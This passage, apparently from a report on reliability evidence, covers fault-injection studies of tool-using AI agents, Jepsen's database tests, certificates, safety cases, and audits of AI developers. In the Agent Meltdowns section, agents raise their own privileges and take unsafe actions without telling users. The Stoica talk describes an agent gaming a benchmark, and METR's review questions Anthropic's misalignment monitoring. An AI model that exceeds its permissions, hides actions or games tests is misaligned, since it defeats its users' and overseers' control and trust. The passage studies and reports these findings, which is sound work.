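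*When Tools Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap, with recovery 37.15 per cent lower after silent errors than after explicit ones. Operators who monitor only error messages will miss silent errors, which their agents are also most likely to miss.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to make the faults realistic. They classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools, and injected faults in the proportions they found. Across 1,350 runs, the average task score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. One of the two models had six times as many parameters as the other, but it kept no larger a share of its score. About 91 per cent of the faults in the mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues call this a stress test, because people are more likely to report a persistent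 fault than one that goes away.

Fault rates from different experiments may not be comparable. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each step, so at 20 per cent a ten-step task has an 89 per cent chance of at least one fault. *MA-Mesh* (2026) abruptly stops agents in a team and corrupts their messages, and it ensures that every run has at least one affected agent.

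Researchers must also establish what the agent knew when it acted. Suppose an airline's tool reports that it has changed a booking when it has not. The agent may look up the booking before telling the customer that it was changed, afterwards, or never. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs with faults of this kind. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point. The agent had seen that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of these runs, so not all 44 show an agent ignoring evidence it already had.

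### Crashes around an agent's actions

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the software that carries out an agent's actions. If the software crashes after changing a record but before reporting back, a retry may make the change twice, while no retry may leave it undone. Xu collected 96 model responses once and replayed them, so that every version of the software faced the same requests. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, with the following results on each:

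| Test | Simpler or reduced version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with invalid authorisation | 100 of 100 carried out | 0 of 100 |
| Repeated effects after a crash or duplicate request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Outcome unknown after a crash that followed the action | 100 of 100, without a check of the target system | 0 of 100 |

The version that did not check the target system produced no duplicates but could not determine whether its actions had succeeded, so preventing repetition and finding out what happened are separate tasks. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the full version's writes of evidence records fail, 75 of 100 trials were left unresolved, because it did not mark an action as finished without a record. That may suit a payment system, but probably not a service that has to answer customers immediately.

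### Ordinary errors that lead agents past their limits

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) injected harmless errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages, and watched what agents did to get around them. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (about 65 per cent), the agent took an unsafe action of at least medium severity, and in half of those it did not tell the user. An AI model graded the runs using categories that the researchers had reviewed, so the rate depends partly on the model's judgement.

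In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarize a file it had no permission to read, but the computer let the agent raise its own privileges without a password. Across four agent systems running OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent raised its privileges in 22 of 72 runs. The PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary obstacle, a mismatched credential. Operators should therefore inject routine errors when they test an agent's permissions, since an agent that meets no obstacles may never try to exceed them.

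One of Jha and colleagues' experiments also went beyond its intended bounds. During a trial run, an agent with real internet access encountered a simulated error on a researcher's website and looked for the missing file elsewhere. It downloaded unrelated files from the researcher's public code repositories, and OpenAI blocked the account because of the files' contents. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved. For the main study, the team removed that website and served copies of the other researchers' pages from inside the test environment, though agents could still reach the rest of the internet.

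## Audits, certificates and safety cases: what vendors publish and what it proves

Few customers can inject faults into a product before they buy it, so most rely on evidence that somebody else has produced. They may see five kinds:

| Evidence | Who chooses the scope | Who usually pays | What a customer can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own description | Vendor | Vendor | Usually nothing |
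| Self-run tests | Vendor | Vendor | Everything, if the vendor publishes the code |
| Certificate against a standard | Vendor picks the product and level, the standard sets the requirements | Vendor | Very little, because the assessor's detailed findings are usually confidential |
| Safety case | Vendor or operator, sometimes under a regulator's rules | Vendor or operator | The reasoning, if it is public |
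| Independent report with published tests | Tester, in discussion with the client | Vendor or tester | The tests, on any version the customer can install |

A vendor may describe its own system, as Anthropic does in its account of how it contains Claude. The best-documented source of independent reports is Jepsen, a consultancy that Kyle Kingsbury founded in 2013. It tests databases, message queues and similar systems that run on several computers.

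### How Jepsen tests a promise

According to Jepsen's *Analysis*, the testers first work out what the system is supposed to do from the vendor's documentation and marketing. They then write a program that installs the system, usually on five to ten Linux machines, sends it requests and causes faults. An engagement lasts at least four weeks, and most last no more than twelve.

Suppose a vendor promises that its system keeps every message it acknowledges. A test of that promise works like this:

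1. Several client programs send messages with unique numbers, while the test software records each request and reply.
2. Another process, which Jepsen calls the nemesis, causes faults at the same time.
3. The testers end the faults, let the system recover and read back every message.
4. A checker looks for messages that the system acknowledged but did not return. A single one breaks the promise.

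If a request timed out, its message may be present or missing, because the system had promised nothing about it.

The faults differ in what they can reveal:

| Fault | How testers cause it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Block traffic between groups of machines | Both groups accept changes and their data diverge |
| Clock | Move a machine's clock by up to several minutes | The system puts changes in the wrong order |
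| Crash or pause | Kill or freeze a program without warning | A machine wakes up and acts on old information |
| Power loss | Kill a program and discard whatever it had not yet flushed to disk | Acknowledged changes vanish |
| Disk | Flip bits, or restore an old piece of a file | A machine returns damaged data or copies it to healthy machines |

Promises about order need a different check. Under strong serializability, the results must look as if the requests had run one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time. Suppose one client books seat 12 and gets confirmation at 10:00:01. At 10:00:02 another client asks about the seat and is told it is free. No order fits these results, because the second request must come after the booking, since it started after the booking was confirmed, and also before the booking, since the reply said the seat was free.

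Jepsen's checker Elle draws an arrow between requests wherever one must precede another, then searches for loops like this one. Jepsen's *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6* explains that Elle's running time grows in proportion to the number of operations, whereas the running time of earlier methods grew exponentially. A loop proves that the database violated its guarantee, but finding no loops doesn't prove that the guarantee holds, because another run might produce one and because Elle cannot detect every anomaly, according to its documentation on cljdoc.

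### Who pays and who controls the text

Jepsen charges vendors a flat weekly fee for an analysis and does others unpaid. Under its ethics policy, it states in every report who funded the work. Clients read drafts and may suggest causes or workarounds, but Jepsen controls the final text. In an older version of the policy, Jepsen promised only that it could veto publication. According to its *Ethics Policy Update*, Jepsen never used the veto, and its contracts have given it final approval since 2016.

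The client chooses the release date, which can be up to three months after the work ends. The test code becomes public on the same day. The delay gives the vendor time to repair faults and warn its customers, but the policy does not require an early warning. Three months is a long time to leave customers unaware of a fault that loses data, especially if they could avoid it by changing a setting.

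According to Jepsen's *Consulting*, some clients commission private analyses, and Jepsen does not disclose that a contract exists unless the client agrees. A customer therefore can't conclude anything from the absence of a published report.

Jepsen acknowledges that being paid by vendors creates pressure for good results. It says there is also pressure the other way, because nobody needs to hire a tester who never finds anything, and clients often worry that a clean report will look like tampering. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that payment matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.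 For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Clients still choose Jepsen and pay it to test their software. Publishing the tests works somewhat like the rechecks in Gujarat, because anyone can run the tests and see whether Jepsen left something out.

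### TigerBeetle, NATS and ParticleDB

Three recent reports had very different results:

| | TigerBeetle | NATS | ParticleDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Who paid | Vendor | Nobody | Vendor |
| Issues reported | 12 | 5 | 96 |
| Most serious loss | Queries omitted results | Acknowledged messages disappeared | Committed data disappeared |
| Faults needed for it | None | Damaged files or power loss | None |
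| Still unresolved | 1 | 3 | 10 in the last version tested |

Jepsen tested some products in more depth than others, so the counts can't be used to rank them. For TigerBeetle, a database for financial accounts, Jepsen wrote a model of more than 1,600 lines that could check almost every operation. For NATS, which passes messages between programs, Jepsen checked little more than whether messages were lost.

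In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) found the database exceptionally resistant to disk damage. When he damaged every machine's files in different places, it usually rebuilt its data from the undamaged parts. Most of the problems he found were crashes or delays, and some crashes came from overly strict checks. For instance, a server could shut down because one bit had changed in unused filler space, although the data was intact.

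The missing query results are the best argument in the report for an outside tester, who also makes mistakes but is less likely to make the same ones as the vendor. One query, which asked for transfers that matched two conditions, returned one transfer instead of nine. TigerBeetle already had four programs that tested queries with random data. Two of them never combined conditions, and the other two happened to generate matching records next to each other, so the faulty code never ran. TigerBeetle's simulator had missed the filler-space crash for a similar reason. It damaged whole sectors of the disk, which checksums caught, but never single bits. Once TigerBeetle changed its tests, they reproduced both problems.

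In *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing*, Bhandari (2026) argues that outside tests of TigerBeetle can check only what the whole database returns, while the company's own simulator can also check the internal state of each copy. For example, it can verify that a copy enters a certain recovery state only after a fault. Kingsbury attributes much of the database's robustness to the company's own testing, so internal and outside testing seem to work best together.

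NATS's developers promise that its JetStream subsystem will keep every message it acknowledges. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) reports that JetStream lost no acknowledged messages when he only cut network connections or paused or crashed programs. But when he damaged data files on a minority of the machines, one run lost 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages.

NATS could also lose data in a power failure, because it acknowledged messages immediately but by default flushed them to disk only every two minutes. If the program crashes, the operating system still holds the unflushed data and can write it later, but a power failure erases it. In one simulated power failure, the system lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages, about 30 seconds' worth.

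NATS engineers answered that most customers put each machine in a separate data-centre zone, which makes simultaneous power failures unlikely. Kingsbury then showed that a power failure on one machine could be enough to lose an acknowledged message. Suppose machines A, B and C hold copies, and the system acknowledges a message once A and B have it in memory. B loses power and restarts without the message. If A then freezes or loses its connection, B and C form a majority and continue without the message, since neither has it.

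Synadia, the company that develops NATS, replied two weeks later in *Jepsen* (Twigg, 2025). It had clarified its documentation and was still working on the damaged files. It said the two-minute default was a compromise between speed and durability, and that customers can set NATS to flush after every write. Kingsbury had asked the company to either change the default or document the danger prominently. Synadia's choice is defensible for a product that often carries temporary data, but customers who never read the documentation still get the riskier setting.

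Orkes makes ParticleDB, a database for AI applications. Kingsbury (2026), in *ParticleDB 1.1.4*, reports that most of the 96 issues it lists could occur with only one server, one client and no faults. Deleted tables came back in distorted forms, and pieces of text turned into numbers. The product's home page had advertised it as "formally proven", but no formal specification was available while Jepsen was testing. The last version Jepsen tested could still lose committed data under its default setting. Orkes says a later version fixes all the remaining issues.

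Orkes paid for that report, so payment evidently does not guarantee a lenient one. The published cases cannot show how many vendors commissioned private reports after seeing their results, or never asked for a report at all.

### ArcadeDB's 34 passes

Another database vendor, ArcadeDB, ran its own tests with Jepsen's free software and announced that all 34 runs had passed. It stated clearly that Jepsen had not reviewed the work, and it published the code and a list of what it had left out.

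Each run lasted at most 90 seconds, so one pass through the set took no more than 51 minutes. By the 3/n rule, 51 minutes without an error can rule out only errors that occur more often than about once every 17 minutes of such testing. ArcadeDB could easily improve on this by running the tests for a week.

The choice of faults matters more. ArcadeDB's tests cut network connections, crashed and paused programs, and changed clocks, but did not damage disks or discard unflushed data. NATS also lost nothing under network cuts, pauses and crashes, so a test limited to those faults would have missed everything serious that Kingsbury found in version 2.12.1. ArcadeDB's tests also set Elle to ignore one class of ordering error, because the way they read data produced false alarms of that kind. They would therefore have missed a real error of that kind.

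A vendor's own tests are more convincing if they have found faults. In Vitastor's *Small, but with transaction isolation* (2026), the developer of Antietcd, a small database for coordinating other programs, describes how Jepsen tests found errors before the work ended successfully. This shows that the tests can detect faults in that product. If a vendor reports only passes, a customer cannot tell from the results whether the tests could have failed. The vendor can settle that doubt with mutation testing, by planting bugs in the software and showing that the tests find them.

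A product can also pass a familiar test without doing its job. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) recounts a talk by Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, about an AI agent that had to build the fastest possible data store. One version ran six times faster than any before it. The agent had detected that the benchmark calculated each value from its key with a fixed formula, so this version recalculated the values instead of storing them.

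### Hosted services and errors in the checker

Jepsen usually tests software that it can install on its own machines. It has also tested some hosted services, but generally without injecting faults, since an outsider cannot cut the power to a cloud provider's server. When it tested Amazon's hosted version of the PostgreSQL database, it found that even in healthy clusters two readers could apparently see two changes in different orders (summarised in Jepsen, 2026). This result gives customers no evidence about what happens when one of Amazon's machines fails, so they have to rely on Amazon for that.

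The test software has faults of its own. On 16 October 2026, Jepsen's *Distributed Systems Safety Research* announced a new release that fixed "a major safety bug" in one of Elle's main checks. Jepsen traced the bug to two errors in Bifurcan, a data structure library that Kingsbury had called "thoroughly tested" in the TigerBeetle report. ArcadeDB used an older release, so repeating its Elle runs would be sensible. Earlier, a 2019 erratum to Jepsen's *YugaByte DB 1.1.9* (2019) disclosed a bug in one of the tests behind that report.

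These corrections are a reason to trust published tests more than confidential ones. Anyone can rerun an old Jepsen test with the repaired checker, but a customer who has only a certificate would probably never learn that the assessor's tools were faulty.

### Certificates and their conditions of use

A safety certificate records an assessor's judgement that a product meets a standard. It normally identifies the model, the software version, the standard and the level achieved, and refers to a safety manual that lists the conditions of use. The assessor judges software mostly by how the vendor specified, wrote and checked it, because testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates.

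The conditions transfer part of the work to the operator. Under IEC 61508, a device that acts only in emergencies reaches safety integrity level 2 if its average probability of failing when needed is between 0.001 and 0.01. Level 1 allows ten times as much. Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and the operator tests it every T hours. The chance that it has already failed is zero just after a test and about T/1,000,000 just before the next, so the average is half of that:

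| Operator tests the valve | Average probability of failure when needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Every three years | 0.013 | 1 |
| Every ten years | 0.044 | 1 |

An operator who skips two annual tests no longer has level 2 protection, although the valve and its certificate have not changed.

ISO 26262 lets vendors develop a car component before they know which car it will go into, provided they write down their assumptions about the car. If the maker of a brake controller assumes that the controller will receive speed readings from two independent sensors, and the carmaker connects both inputs to one sensor, the controller's safety assessment no longer applies. The carmaker therefore has to check every assumption. Customers should ask for the safety manual before they buy, because it may contain duties they cannot carry out.

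### How engineers build and attack a safety case

After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore oil and gas installations to have safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

For the braking monitor in the earlier examples, the main claim might be that the car will stop before any stationary obstacle on a dry road at speeds up to 20 m/s. The engineers would divide this into smaller claims: the radar measures the gap correctly, the monitor switches to the fallback before the gap falls below the stopping distance, and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². They would support each with evidence, such as sensor trials, a proof about the switching code and brake tests. They would also have to explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

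A reviewer can challenge the safety case by finding a counterexample, such as the test in which a radar fault was injected at 48 metres and the car hit the dummy. The reviewer can also accept the evidence but argue that it doesn't support the claim, for instance if every brake test used new tyres. The hardest gaps to find are hazards the case never mentions, such as an obstacle that drops from a lorry 20 metres ahead.

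People who want approval for a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft type the year before, leaving about 40 per cent of the hazards open. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. An operator should therefore assign someone who gains nothing from a safety case's approval to look for faults in it.

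### Waymo's operating record

A long record of use can be strong evidence in a safety case if the events it counts are common enough. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles on those roads, they would have had 810 over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have had about 146. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but the comparison is still open to dispute because Waymo chose the human benchmark and had to adjust it for where its cars drive and for minor crashes that people never report.

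The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Drivers in the United States have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would only put their rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human average.

The analysis also combines many software versions, and a new version could introduce a new fault. Old faults can also go unnoticed through years of heavy use. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) describes a bug that had been in SQLite, one of the world's most widely used databases, since 2010. SQLite's developers apparently did not know about it until 2026, and had to add special code to trigger it.

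### From the audit to the customer's own system

Suppose an audit found that a database keeps every acknowledged message. Customers can conclude that their own system does the same only if they run the version the auditors tested, they use the same configuration, the auditors tried the faults that their system will meet, and the audit covered what it appears to cover.

Audits often cover a different version of the software from the one customers run or are advised to run. Jepsen tested TigerBeetle up to version 0.16.30, but Kingsbury sensibly recommended version 0.16.43, which contained later repairs, so the test results do not strictly apply to the version he recommended. Some customers of Orkes were still running ParticleDB 1.0.0 when Jepsen tested 1.1.4 and later. Jepsen's list of published analyses has only one entry for ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, and it dates from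 2013.

Configuration can matter as much as the version. A NATS customer who flushes every write has different protection from one who keeps the default of flushing every two minutes. In March 2026, Jepsen reported that MariaDB Galera Cluster could lose committed transactions when several machines crashed in quick succession, even with the vendor's recommended settings.

A clean test result can depend on which faults the testers choose. On 4 January 2016 Jepsen reported no ordering errors in version 2.1.5 of the RethinkDB database under network cuts and pauses. Eighteen days later, Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016) reported lost updates and other serious errors in version 2.1.5. The testers had begun to add and remove machines during the tests, as operators do.

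Kingsbury lists what he left out of his tests. He tested ParticleDB on a single server, because the copies Orkes supplied could not replicate data across several. He did not check whether NATS delivers messages in order. A vendor can easily drop such limits when it shortens a report for a sales page. Orkes's documentation called two of ParticleDB's settings "Jepsen-safe" without defining the term.

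If customers are 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 66 per cent sure of all four. They can remove much of the doubt about version and configuration by running the published tests on their own set-up. A bug report is easier to use than a reported pass, because customers who run the affected version need only check whether their use could trigger the bug.

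### Effects on vendors and customers

Vendors often fix the faults Jepsen finds. By the time Jepsen's report on TigerBeetle appeared, the company had dealt with every issue but one and had extended its own tests. In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, Kingsbury (2026) found three serious faults in one of Orkes's products. The product could lose a job or mark it complete without running it, and Orkes patched all three faults. In late 2023 Jepsen reported that a MariaDB setting called "repeatable read" did not provide repeatable reads, and within about a year MariaDB had added an option intended to correct this.

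Other responses were weaker. NATS kept its default. *Capela dda5892* (Kingsbury, 2025) reported 22 issues in Capela, a programming environment that had not yet been released, and its makers had fixed two of them by the time of publication. Vendors sometimes reject a finding, and Redpanda (2022) publicly listed the problems it had fixed separately from those it thought it should not fix.

It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from publication. A vendor that pays for an analysis already intends to act on it, and TigerBeetle made most of its repairs before publication. NATS had repaired one of the reported faults independently. Still, a fixed publication date gives a vendor a reason to finish its repairs, and others can copy the method from the public tests. TiDB's developer had written its own Jepsen tests for the database before Jepsen reviewed and expanded them.

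The evidence about customers is weaker. Jepsen says that users have shown "surprising goodwill" towards vendors that accept public criticism. ScyllaDB (2020), a database vendor, wrote that many of its competitors used Jepsen as a "checkmark" for their claims. Both have an interest in the matter, and neither measured whether customers trusted a product more or chose a better one. If buyers check only whether a product has been tested, a vendor gains as much from a narrow test as from a thorough one.

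### Outside audits of AI developers

Independent review of AI developers is newer, and outsiders can repeat much less of it. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

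METR thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters because the reason METR found most convincing will weaken as the models become more capable. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could not have discovered this, which is a good reason to give auditors access to confidential material.

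Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They made this commitment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all the standards. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

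If developers choose and pay these auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Random assignment, payment from a central fund and rechecks by a second auditor would make the design stronger. Publishing every test, as Jepsen does, would be harder, because some tests of dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model, and developers could train future models to pass the published tests. Auditors could still publish their scope, the versions they examined, what the developer refused to show them and who paid them. The versions are particularly important if audits are annual, because developers release new models several times a year and a customer may be using one that no auditor has examined.
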